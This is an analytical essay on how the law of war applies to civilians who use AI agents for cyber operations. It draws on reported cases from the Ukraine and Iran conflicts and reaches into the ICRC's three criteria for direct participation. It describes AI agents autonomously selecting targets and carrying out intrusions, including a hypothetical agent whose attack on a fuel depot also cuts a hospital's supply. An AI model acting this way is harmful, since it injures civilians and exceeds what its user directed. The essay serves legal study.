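# When civilians running AI cyber tools become direct participants in hostilities

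## When the law of war lets a civilian be attacked

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. It protects civilians from attack, but a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. Direct participation in hostilities means specific acts that a civilian carries out as part of the fighting. This rule is easy to apply to someone who shoots at soldiers, but much harder to apply to a programmer who tells an AI system to disrupt an enemy army's supplies and then goes off to do something else.

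Civilian protection came late to the treaties. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in the foreword to Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, that when states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, armies fought along clear frontlines and the people who needed help were wounded soldiers. New weapons later killed civilians in large numbers. After the Second World War, civilians also fought more often, first in wars of national liberation and then in civil wars. In 1977, states concluded Additional Protocol I for international armed conflicts and Additional Protocol II for non-international ones. Both protect civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

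### Armed conflict and the principle of distinction

IHL's rules on the conduct of hostilities apply only in an armed conflict. An international armed conflict is one between states. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 18*, part of an online collection of invented cases with legal analysis, follows the prevailing view that any resort to armed force between states is enough, however brief. A non-international armed conflict is one between a government and an organised armed group, or between two such groups. It exists only if the violence reaches a certain intensity and each armed group has a minimum level of organisation, such as a leadership and the ability to impose discipline. Cyber operations alone will rarely be intense enough to start a non-international conflict.

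IHL covers an act committed during a war only if the act is connected with the conflict. Rodenhäuser (2026) writes in *Civilian hackers in war* that extortion by hackers purely for personal gain remains ordinary crime, even on the territory of a warring state, but that IHL applies to someone who hacks a belligerent out of outrage at an event in the war, because the conflict was the reason for acting.

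The central rule in a conflict is the principle of distinction. Parties must always distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Both Additional Protocols set out the exception for people, the first in Article 51(3) and the second in Article 13(3). Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". By November 2008, 168 states had joined the first Protocol and 164 the second. The rule is also customary law, so it binds states that have joined neither Protocol.

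The word "direct" excludes the general help that civilians have always given their side in war. Civilians who make weapons, grow food, run the administration or support the government keep their protection. The words "for such time as" make the loss of protection temporary, so a civilian who stops participating regains it.

While a civilian's protection is lost, enemy forces may target that person as they would a soldier. When they strike a military objective nearby, they need not count that person among the civilians whose likely deaths they must weigh against the military gain. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) point out in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, that this loss of protection follows from military necessity and is not a punishment for a crime. IHL does not forbid adult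 civilians to take part in hostilities, though some lawyers have argued that it does.

All this depends on both sides being able to predict who counts as a civilian protected from attack. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) describes distinction as a shared classification that lets enemies coordinate on restraint even when they distrust each other. Each side spares the other's civilians because it expects the same in return. *Will the centre hold?* (Mačák, 2023) argues that the growing number of civilians active on the digital battlefield weakens the principle as well as endangering those civilians. This seems right, because soldiers who come to think that anyone with a laptop may be part of the fighting have less reason to hold their fire.

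### Who is not a civilian

In an international armed conflict, a civilian is anyone who belongs neither to a party's armed forces nor to a *levée en masse*. A *levée en masse*, which is rare, consists of inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, carry them openly and respect the laws of war. If doubt remains about a person's status, the enemy must treat that person as a civilian.

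Each state's own law determines who is a member of its regular armed forces. Enemy forces may attack any member except medical and religious personnel, so an army cook or a technician in a military cyber unit is as lawful a target as an infantryman.

Irregular fighters are harder to classify. The Third Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on prisoners of war, covers militias and volunteer corps that belong to a party to the conflict and meet four conditions: they have a commander who answers for subordinates, have a fixed distinctive sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly, and follow the laws of war in their operations. Additional Protocol I defines armed forces more broadly, to include all organised groups under a command responsible to a party, and requires them to have an internal disciplinary system.

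Writers disagree about what the four conditions determine. Buchan (2016), in *Cyber Warfare and the Status of Anonymous under International Humanitarian Law*, and the Cyber Law Toolkit treat them as tests of combatant status itself. Melzer argues that they govern only what happens after capture. On this reading, an organised unit that fights for a state without uniforms is still part of that state's armed forces. The enemy may attack its members at any time, and might not owe them prisoner-of-war status if it captures them. Melzer's reading is persuasive because otherwise a group could gain the stronger protection of civilians simply by failing to distinguish itself from them.

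A militia must also "belong to" a party to the conflict, which requires at least a working relationship between the two, declared or tacit. In Rodenhäuser's two cyber examples, a state might announce on social media that a group is operating on its behalf and with its approval, or it might hire a group by contract.

Non-international conflicts have no combatants in this legal sense and no prisoners of war, but the law still has to distinguish an armed group's fighters from the many people who support the group in other ways. Melzer does so with the concept of a continuous combat function, under which a person ceases to be a civilian on taking up a lasting role in the group that involves direct participation in hostilities. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped for such a role qualifies even before carrying out a first hostile act. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists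 do not qualify, however long they serve, unless they also fight. The enemy may attack a person with a continuous combat function at any time until that function ends, but may attack an occasional civilian participant only during each act.

### Why loose online groups rarely qualify

Most hackers who join a war fit none of these categories. Buchan applies the conditions to Anonymous, an online collective whose members forced many Israeli government websites offline during the 2014 fighting between Israel and Hamas. People joined or left by logging on to or off a discussion board. A few skilled members suggested targets, gave advice and made announcements in the collective's name, but they could not order anyone to act or to stop, so there was no responsible command. Buchan considers whether the discussion board could count as a headquarters, the Guy Fawkes mask as a uniform and exclusion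 from chatrooms as discipline, but concludes that none of these is close enough to a military organisation.

The requirements to wear a distinctive sign and carry arms openly are hard to apply to hackers, because their opponents don't see them. Buchan interprets both conditions by their purpose, so they matter only when ignoring them would lead an enemy to mistake civilians for fighters. Anonymous did not meet even this looser standard, because its members had made their operations look as if they came from ordinary civilian users. There was also no sign that Hamas controlled the collective. Buchan therefore classes its members as civilians, whether the 2014 conflict was international or non-international.

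CCDCOE's *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine* (2022), from a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, also places the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking force, outside the organised armed groups whose members can be combatants. ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight*, an account of a newer Toolkit case, reports the same conclusion about a fictional collective that a state's officials sometimes praise and occasionally work with. Rodenhäuser writes that a group that coordinates only through open channels, where anyone can take part, would probably not count as organised.

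Working online does not by itself disqualify a group. Greipl and colleagues accept that a decentralised command could be enough if the group has clear rules and can enforce them with sanctions. They report doubts about whether informal penalties, such as criticism or exclusion, would be enough.

Working for a government does not make someone a combatant. *Scenario 18* of the Cyber Law Toolkit describes four teams on one side of a war between states. Members of the army's cyber unit, who wear uniforms and hold ranks, are combatants. The interior ministry's emergency team, which guards government networks, and a team that spreads the government's story online are both made up of civilians. Members of a nationalist hacker group with its own leadership and no link to the state are also civilians in the war between the states. But if the group's campaign were intense enough to create a separate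 non-international conflict with the enemy state, members with a continuous combat function would lose their protection from attack.

If these people were combatants, the enemy could attack them at any time, even when they were doing nothing hostile. But if captured, they would normally become prisoners of war, and the captor could not prosecute them for acts of war that IHL permits. A civilian hacker has no such immunity, even for an operation that broke no rule of IHL. Rodenhäuser considers formal integration into the armed forces a much clearer way for a state to give its volunteers this immunity than relying on the militia conditions, which are uncertain in the cyber setting.

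### The Interpretive Guidance

Whether someone who remains a civilian may be attacked depends on the meaning of "a direct part in hostilities", which no treaty defines. Most discussion starts from the 2009 Interpretive Guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC began the work with the TMC Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague, and together they held five informal meetings in The Hague and Geneva between 2003 and 2008. Each meeting brought together 40 to 50 legal experts from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations, all speaking in a private capacity. Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser, ran the process from 2004 and wrote the text, which has ten recommendations with a commentary on each.

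The Guidance is not legally binding. Only states can make binding law, through treaties or through practice they follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and only states or a competent court can give a binding interpretation of it. The positions are the ICRC's alone and do not necessarily match the majority view at the meetings. Melzer also says that they concern when a person may be targeted during hostilities, and are no basis for deciding how a captor must treat a detainee. The examples in the commentary illustrate principles and do not settle cases in advance.

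The Guidance has still been widely influential. Greipl and colleagues note that several courts and tribunals have cited it, states refer to it in military manuals, and some UN bodies have relied on it. The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, generally agreed with its criteria. Michael Schmitt, who edited that manual, had argued in a 2010 critique that the Guidance leans further towards protecting civilians than state practice supports. Melzer replied to him and other critics. Schmitt's own group of experts still accepted the criteria, which suggests that the dispute is more about how to interpret them than whether to use them.

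There are three criteria, and an act must meet all of them to count as direct participation:

1. Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy protected persons or objects.
2. Direct causation: there must be a sufficiently close causal link between the harm and the act, or between the harm and a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
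3. Belligerent nexus: the design of the act must be to help one side in the conflict by harming the other.

### AI that drafts, AI that asks, AI that acts alone

The Guidance was written with human participants in mind. Much now depends on how much of the operation a person hands over to an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. The user is the civilian who instructs and launches the agent. The developer is the company or person who builds the agent, or the model inside it, and makes it available.

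Saito and colleagues consider three scenarios. In the first, a volunteer asks a language model for help writing an attack tool, edits the result, and runs it by hand against a military target. In the second, an agent may propose steps that its user would never have thought of, but the user reviews and approves each one before it happens. In the third, the agent acts alone after the user states a goal, sets some operating parameters and launches it. Over the following hours or days, the agent chooses the weak points, methods and timing, and adapts when it meets defences.

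AI is already being used outside the laboratory to carry out cyber operations. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic that an actor, allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group, had misused the company's coding agent in an espionage campaign. The actor used AI "not just as an advisor" but to execute the cyberattacks. A state-sponsored group raises different legal questions from a civilian volunteer, but civilians can also rent AI agents.

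In the middle scenario, a person approves the agent's steps, but Saito and colleagues observe that this approval becomes a weaker safeguard as agents get better at generating and framing the options they present. A person who clicks "yes" to a long run of steps without understanding them has come close to letting the agent act alone.

### The programmer and the fuel depot

In a hypothetical case, States A and B are fighting an international armed conflict. A programmer in State A with no military ties rents a hosted AI agent, which runs on a company's servers, and tells it to disrupt fuel distribution to State B's army. The programmer does not specify a depot or a method, and stops watching after launching the agent.

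| Time | Hours since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 0 | The user launches the agent and stops watching |
| Thursday 07:00 | 70 | The dispatch system at a fuel depot in State B fails |
| Thursday 16:00 | 79 | The dispatch system works again |
| Friday 12:00 | 99 | The agent stops running |

During the nine-hour failure, the depot cannot send out fuel as planned, so a brigade of State B's army receives its fuel late. The failure also stops fuel deliveries for a hospital's generators. The user never mentioned these deliveries and may never have thought about them.

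On these facts, the programmer is a civilian. The programmer belongs to no army or militia, answers to no commander, and is not taking up arms to resist an approaching invasion. State A may welcome the delay to the brigade, but it has no agreement with the programmer, not even a tacit one. State B may therefore attack the programmer only if launching the agent was direct participation in hostilities, which these facts do not settle, and only while that participation lasted.

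## What civilian hackers have done in recent wars, with and without AI

Civilian hackers have taken sides in many wars. A civilian hacker is a person outside any party's armed forces who conducts cyber operations connected with an armed conflict. So-called patriotic hackers allegedly attacked Georgian government websites during Georgia's war with Russia in 2008, and in 2015 Anonymous declared war on the Islamic State group. Rodenhäuser describes the scale of today's civilian involvement as unprecedented, with thousands of people in some groups' chat channels.

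Applying the law to an operation requires knowing what it did and who carried it out. Both are hard to establish because groups exaggerate their successes and some governments run their own operations under the names of supposed activist groups.

### The IT Army of Ukraine

Ukrainian officials had discussed a volunteer cyber force for several years before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022) says they were partly inspired by the success of Estonia's volunteer cyber unit. That unit does purely defensive work within an existing military structure, but Ukraine improvised a different kind of force. On 26 February, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, publicly called for volunteers, and within weeks the IT Army's channel on the messaging service Telegram had about 300,000 subscribers. Far fewer people probably took part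 in operations, since subscribing required no skill or commitment.

The IT Army has a public side and an in-house team. On the public side, administrators posted targets two or three times a week, and volunteers attacked them with tools that anyone could download. Most of these attacks were distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or service with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Saito and colleagues say the in-house team probably has links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services. Soesanto records in *Ukraine's Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace* that the IT Army also carried out destructive operations between February 2022 and July 2023.

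Until 2 October 2022, the IT Army's Telegram channel listed the websites and network addresses to attack, so the Russians could also see what to defend. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the operators then switched to coordinating attacks through a DDoS tool that hides the targets, and promised to report the results afterwards. A volunteer can run this tool without knowing the target, and so gives up the choice of target much as the programmer does, but to other people rather than to an agent.

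The IT Army says it aims to help Ukraine win by "crippling aggressor economies" and blocking financial, infrastructure and government services. In line with that aim, it has targeted Russian banks, online pharmacies, food delivery services and retailers. Saito and colleagues class the Moscow Stock Exchange and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, as "military-adjacent" targets. That label seems too broad, because both contribute to the fighting much less directly than a fuel depot that supplies a brigade.

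An outage in Russian-occupied Ukraine is one of the better-confirmed effects of Ukrainian volunteer hacking. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, reports that an attack knocked the largest telecoms operators and internet providers there offline. Russian internet providers acknowledged it and blamed "Ukrainian hacker groups". Their account is credible because they had little reason to invent a failure of their own networks, but the phrase could refer to groups other than the IT Army.

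The IT Army has also said that it attacked a Russian satellite communications system, several internet providers and a ticket payment system. Outsiders struggle to verify many such claims, according to The Record's *How Ukraine's volunteer hackers have created a 'coordinated machine' around low-level attacks*. *The IT Army of Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that observers have documented fewer attacks by the IT Army since 2022, as other Ukrainian groups have formed independently of it.

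The IT Army's tie to the state is close but unclear. A minister launched it, and CEPA writes that it works with the defence ministry but also describes it as independent of the government. Ordinary volunteers are civilians, but anyone in the in-house team who belongs to Ukraine's armed forces is a combatant, even when working with civilians on the same operation.

### KillNet and NoName057(16)

Groups on the Russian side, including KillNet and NoName057(16), have run sustained DDoS campaigns against targets in Ukraine and the West. KillNet called for attacks on hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries and carried some out, causing temporary disruption. Rodenhäuser argues that the harm from such operations depends on how exposed the target is as well as on the hackers' skill, and so disagrees with some commentators who dismiss the attacks as vandalism. An outage that a hospital could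 normally work around may be serious when the war has filled its wards.

Rodenhäuser finds that most civilian hacker groups have no link to a state or an unclear one, so one can tell little from a group's patriotic branding about who directs it. These groups also move between wars. SOCRadar (2026), a security company's log of the war on Iran, records that pro-Russian hackers joined on 3 March and that NoName057(16) later focused on Cyprus.

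### Volunteers and state fronts in the wars with Iran

Rodenhäuser also lists the India-Pakistan and Israel-Hamas conflicts among those in which civilian hackers have operated, but does not describe particular operations. More detail is available on Iran, which has fought Israel twice since June 2025.

In the first of these wars, which lasted about two weeks, apparently genuine volunteers joined almost at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, by the network analysis company Graphika, lists Arabian Ghosts, Liwaa Mohammed, DieNet and other pro-Palestinian groups. They began claiming DDoS attacks on Israeli targets, including the Bank of Israel, media outlets and government agencies, in the days after Israel's first strikes on 13 June, and activity peaked on 14 June. The groups' claims are not proof that the attacks worked. Graphika calls this activity "organic", as distinct from government-run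 campaigns.

Iran has also been a target. A hacking group called Predatory Sparrow has carried out destructive operations there, including against financial institutions. It may not be a volunteer group, since many reports link it to Israel, according to the security company SentinelOne's 2026 assessment, *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*. In June 2026 an attack on shared communications infrastructure disrupted services at four Iranian banks, and nine days later a second attack disrupted card services at three of them. Iranian authorities reported both attacks, but nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

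The United States and Israel began the second war on 28 February 2026 by bombing Iran. Two days later the security company Sophos reported "a surge in hacktivist activity, but not an escalation in risk", according to SecurityWeek. Hacktivists are people who hack for a political cause. Old groups returned and new ones appeared, and Sophos found one criminal group offering free membership to hacktivists who would attack Israel. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, judged in the first week that most claims of successful hacks were probably false or exaggerated.

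SentinelOne suggests a way to test such claims about industrial systems. A picture of a control panel shows at most that someone could see the panel. Progressively stronger claims require evidence that the hacker could change a setting, that the change affected the process, and that something physical happened as a result. The table compares some claims from 2026 with what the targets or outside analysts confirmed. It draws on FDD, SentinelOne and Hackread's *Handala Claims Israeli Radar Hack, But Evidence Shows Phone Admin Panel*.

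| Target | Claim | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker, a US medical technology company | Handala said that it had wiped thousands of devices and stolen data | Worldwide disruption to ordering, manufacturing and shipping; Stryker did not confirm Handala's figures |
| Infrastructure and fuel stations in Jordan | Several groups said that they had broken in | Jordan said that it had stopped an Iranian attack on the system that manages its wheat silos |
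| California Water Service, a US utility | Handala said that it could have interrupted the water supply | Access to billing data and a positioning system for field crews; the utility's early findings showed no disruption to water |
| An Israeli radar | Handala said that it had hacked the radar | The evidence showed a phone system's administration panel |

The 11 March attack on Stryker did the most damage of these. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* reports that the attack also disrupted medical supply chains, but expects Iran's cyber operations to have little effect on the course of the war.

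The US government says that Handala, which looks like an activist group, is a front for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. In March the Justice Department seized four web domains that it said the ministry had used for hacking and psychological operations. The Record reported that the FBI's seizure warrant described campaigns under several names, and that the operations using these sites went back to 2022. PBS, however, describes Handala as a pro-Iranian network that operates independently of Tehran.

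The Justice Department's account is more convincing, even though it comes from a government at war with Iran. It rests on shared websites for leaked material, Iranian internet addresses and a common pattern of operations. SentinelOne finds that evidence strong enough to treat Handala and two other supposed groups as related fronts in a system linked to the ministry. It also warns against assuming that everyone who cooperates with such a front works for it. Ideological allies may share targets with a front or repeat its claims without taking orders from it, and criminals may sell it network access.

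Governments attribute some of the most serious confirmed effects of cyberattacks in 2026 to hackers with ties to the Iranian state. On 7 April six US agencies warned that such hackers had interfered with industrial equipment at water, energy and other organisations, in some cases disrupting operations and causing financial losses. On 11 and 12 October someone tampered with refrigeration at more than 700 shops in France, causing fires, damaged equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026).

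The Revolutionary Guard is part of Iran's armed forces, so its members are combatants. Handala's operators may not be, because the intelligence ministry is a civilian body. Knowing that a group is a state front is therefore not enough to tell whether its members are civilians.

### How hackers have used AI in these wars

The first documented uses of AI were modest. Microsoft reported in 2024 that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar and to help with routine programming. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group tied to the Revolutionary Guard, which had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write hacking scripts. In both cases, people used the model to help prepare work that they then carried out themselves.

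By late 2025 some hackers were giving AI a larger role. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, the coding agent both carried out attacks and analysed the intelligence it collected, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. A later case is more closely connected to a war. Anthropic reported that Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the company's model Claude against more than 20 organisations in Europe and Ukraine between December 2025 and August 2026. *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the targets included intelligence services, military bodies and defence contractors.

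CyberAv3ngers has also moved beyond individual chatbot accounts. In October 2026 the security company Recorded Future found software for using several AI models, and chat applications for Persian speakers, on servers that the group probably used. Other servers associated with the group were communicating with infrastructure that hosts Claude, although Recorded Future did not confirm any misuse. The company also did not establish that AI played a part in the French refrigeration attacks, or independently tie the group to them (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). An Israeli incident responder told the US broadcaster NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers learn quickly how to manipulate such equipment, but this informed opinion does not show that AI caused the damage in France.

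The evidence about Handala's use of AI is also limited. SentinelOne reports that AI probably helped write at least one recent data-wiping script, and expects that Iranian operators are also using AI for translation and impersonation. It concludes that AI has so far made these hackers more efficient without giving them a new kind of mission.

All these users have ties to a state. Civilian volunteers may well use AI in the same ways, since chatbots are cheap and volunteers need no permission to ask one for help with a script. But developers can only report misuse they detect on their own services, and they have most reason to investigate and publicise government-backed groups, so volunteers who use AI for small jobs could easily escape notice.

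### What AI agents can do

In 2024 Fang and other academic researchers showed that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a test set of known software flaws when given their public descriptions. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none. The team then built a system in which one agent planned the work and gave tasks to specialised agents. It had no prior description of the flaws, but it exploited some that a single agent could not. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models and the software around them have improved greatly.

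In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure without human direction. Anthropic gave major software firms early access so they could fix their products, and warned that adversaries would inevitably try to exploit similar abilities. Besides finding flaws, an agent in an operation like the programmer's must choose a target, get into its network and keep going when something fails.

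Agents are also improving at longer sequences of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that they are making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios (*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*). In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

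On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Many attackers were using software designed for security testing, combined with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that these agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and cost little to run at scale. They also make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can detect them easily.

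The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were discovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers are mainly using AI to exploit old, neglected weaknesses more quickly.

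AI may help civilian volunteers more by reducing the time and expertise they need than by giving them new techniques. Staff at the security company Claroty used AI to reproduce six months of research on the type of refrigeration equipment hit in France. Sabin reports that this took 28 minutes and cost about $6. Most volunteers in Ukraine had used ready-made tools that could do little more than overload a website. With an AI agent, someone with the same skills might attempt an operation that once required a specialist.

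Hacking agents are also easy to obtain. Recorded Future found one open-source agent, which carries out break-ins largely on its own, running on 1,506 servers on 21 October 2026 and on 2,978 by 19 November, across 58 countries. The figures don't measure how many people attacked anyone with the agent, and some may be using it for legitimate testing. IntelFusions reports that, according to records from one exposed server, the agent had issued about 7,000 commands and filed 54 findings.

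### Whether a volunteer has launched an autonomous agent

Saito and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had documented civilian hacktivists using an autonomous multi-agent system in the Russia–Ukraine war. Several incidents reported that autumn resemble the kind of use they described.

The closest case is an attack that Google disclosed in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) says an AI system carried out the attack successfully on its own but left obvious traces. The target was in France, according to *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* (The Jerusalem Post). France supports Ukraine, so the attack could be connected with the war. But people speak Russian in many countries, and the hackers could have been criminals or state employees as easily as volunteers.

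In October, attackers used a system of 44 AI agents against targets in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). The same month, an attack involving a publicly available AI tool hit the European Commission and reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll, for more than ten days. The Commission gave no motive, and press reports identified the tool as one that the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026).

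None of these incidents has a publicly confirmed link to civilian volunteers taking part in a war. The June finding therefore still seems to hold in early December 2026, and no case has been confirmed from the war on Iran either. This is only weak evidence that no volunteer has done it, because investigators often cannot identify attackers, and Saito and colleagues point out that someone who runs an agent on a personal computer leaves no log with a hosting company.

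Agents available in late 2026 could carry out an operation like the programmer's, but they might not succeed. Agents have carried out intrusions without human direction, and human hackers have caused physical damage by interfering with industrial equipment. But there is no publicly known case in which a civilian gave an agent only an objective and the agent then disrupted an army's supplies, as in the fuel-depot case. Volunteers on record have mostly made civilian websites and services unavailable, whereas the programmer set out to obstruct an army and delayed a brigade's fuel.

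## How much harm an operation must be likely to cause

The first of the Interpretive Guidance's three criteria is the threshold of harm. An act meets it if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that IHL protects from attack. The bar is much lower for military harm than for civilian harm, so obstructing an army meets the threshold more easily than disrupting civilian services.

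### Harm to an army

Melzer sets almost no minimum for military harm and does not require death or physical damage. Unarmed sabotage that disturbs an army's deployments, logistics or communications is enough, and so is clearing mines that the enemy has laid. Interfering electronically with a military computer network can also be enough, whether the hacker disrupts the network or only takes information from it. But a civilian does not cause military harm by refusing to help an army, for example as a scout or informant.

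Germany has endorsed the example of network interference, according to CCDCOE's *Direct participation in hostilities*, which collects state positions. France gives the similar example of breaking into a military system to gather tactical intelligence for an attack. The United Kingdom says civilians lose protection when their cyber operations "amount to attacks", a legal term with a narrower meaning. If the United Kingdom counts only attacks, it requires much more military harm than Melzer does, but its statement does not rule out that civilians could also lose protection for lesser acts.

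Greipl and colleagues write that a wide variety of civilian cyber activities could seem to meet this low threshold, and that the experts they consulted questioned whether the law needs a clearer account of which digital effects count. Before the Guidance was published, some participants at the ICRC's expert meetings already called the wording too wide and vague, and feared that armies might read it as permission to kill civilians without military necessity. Melzer refers them to a later part of the Guidance, which limits the force an army may use against people who have lost their protection. This only partly answers their concern, since a hacker who has caused a trivial disruption still has to rely on the enemy's restraint. A sensible minimum would be an effect that makes the army delay, change or give up something it was doing.

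### Harm to civilians

An act that is unlikely to affect the military must be likely to cause death, injury or destruction to meet the harm threshold. Melzer's clear examples are sniping at civilians and shelling a village. Interrupting electricity, water or food supplies does not meet the threshold, nor does manipulating computer networks, even though such acts can do serious harm and may be unlawful.

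Suppose one hacker in State A cuts a State B army unit's communications for ten minutes. Another cuts the electricity to a State B town for a day, with no effect on the army and no likely deaths or injuries. If the other two criteria are met, State B may attack the first hacker during the operation, but it must not attack the second. Yet the first hacker may have broken no rule of IHL, while the second may well have, because IHL requires parties to direct operations only against military objectives and to take constant care to spare civilians.

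Rodenhäuser explains that only participation of a military nature justifies using force against a civilian. State B can still prosecute the second hacker under its own law, or intern that person if it has imperative reasons of security. This explanation is reasonable because the loss of protection is not a punishment and killing the second hacker would do little to weaken State A's forces. It is harder to accept when people need the service to stay alive.

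Cutting off a service may still meet the threshold, because it can kill people. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of an operation against an electricity network that cuts a hospital's power and kills patients in intensive care. Several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, count such foreseeable indirect effects when deciding whether an operation is an attack. Rodenhäuser makes a similar point about a DDoS operation against an air-raid warning system, since people who receive no warning may die. Cutting a town's power for a week in midwinter could also meet the threshold, though an hour's cut in June would not.

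### Whether lost function or lost data is destruction

IHL defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Some of its most important rules, including the ban on excessive incidental harm to civilians, apply only to attacks. States widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or physically damage objects. They disagree about operations that only disable a system or delete data. This matters here because Melzer's clearest examples of direct participation without military harm are attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

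The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) sets out a scale of positions on when a cyber operation is an attack. At one end, no cyber operation would ever be an attack, because none is violent in itself, but nobody seems to defend that view publicly. The table applies the other four positions to two operations against a civilian bank. Each position includes everything in the rows above it and adds to it.

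| What makes a cyber operation an attack | Flooding the bank's website for a day | Wiping the bank's customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected death, injury or physical damage | No | No |
| Loss of function that requires new physical parts | No | Only if the bank must replace hardware |
| Loss of function without physical damage | Depends on how much disruption counts | Yes, if the bank's systems stop working |
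| Loss or corruption of data alone | Depends on how much disruption counts | Yes, for at least some kinds of data |

Most states have taken no position on whether a cyber operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states whose published positions mention the notion of attack. Twelve do not require physical damage, six require physical effects or something comparable, and six leave the question open.

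States that take the broad view disagree on how much disruption is enough. France counts an operation that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily, but only if the other side must act to restore it. Costa Rica counts any disabling of a system, reversible or not. Ireland argues that under a narrower reading, someone could make a civilian electricity or banking network useless without breaching essential rules that protect civilians.

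Israel takes the narrow view. It counts a loss of function only if physical damage causes it or is likely to follow from it, as when a power cut at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. Ukraine's recent position also counts a loss of function that requires new physical parts to repair. New Zealand's position is hard to classify because it refers to a loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE classifies the position as broad, while Biggio and Kastelic take the phrase to mean permanent loss and classify the position as narrow.

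Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an object that IHL can protect. Seven say that it is, two say that it is not, and two want further study. The two that disagree argue that an object is something visible and tangible, though they accept that tampering with data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The ICRC replies that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical, tax and bank records, would create a serious gap in protection. The ICRC's argument is stronger in practical terms, because a hospital can replace a computer more easily than its patients' records.

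A broad reading of "attack" protects a bank's customers by applying more rules to anyone who targets the bank. But if that reading also governs the threshold of harm, it exposes a civilian hacker who disables the bank's network to lethal force. The ICRC's positions are in tension. Its 2009 Guidance says that manipulating computer networks does not meet the threshold without military harm, but the ICRC now regards an operation designed to disable a computer network as an attack. Rodenhäuser accepts that some operations by civilian hackers may meet the threshold because they are attacks, but thinks that many DDoS operations will not.

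It would be better to decide separately whether an operation is an attack and whether the enemy may kill the person behind it. A broad definition of attack can then protect the operation's victims without settling the second question. This fits how Melzer treats power and water cuts, which stop things working without destroying them. The drawback is that some attacks on civilian objects would fall below the threshold, although Melzer presents such attacks as the least controversial examples of meeting it.

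### Three common operations

Defacing a defence ministry's website would probably not meet the threshold, and Rodenhäuser reports wide agreement on this. The defacement may embarrass the ministry, but its forces can carry on as before. The answer would change if soldiers relied on the site for orders.

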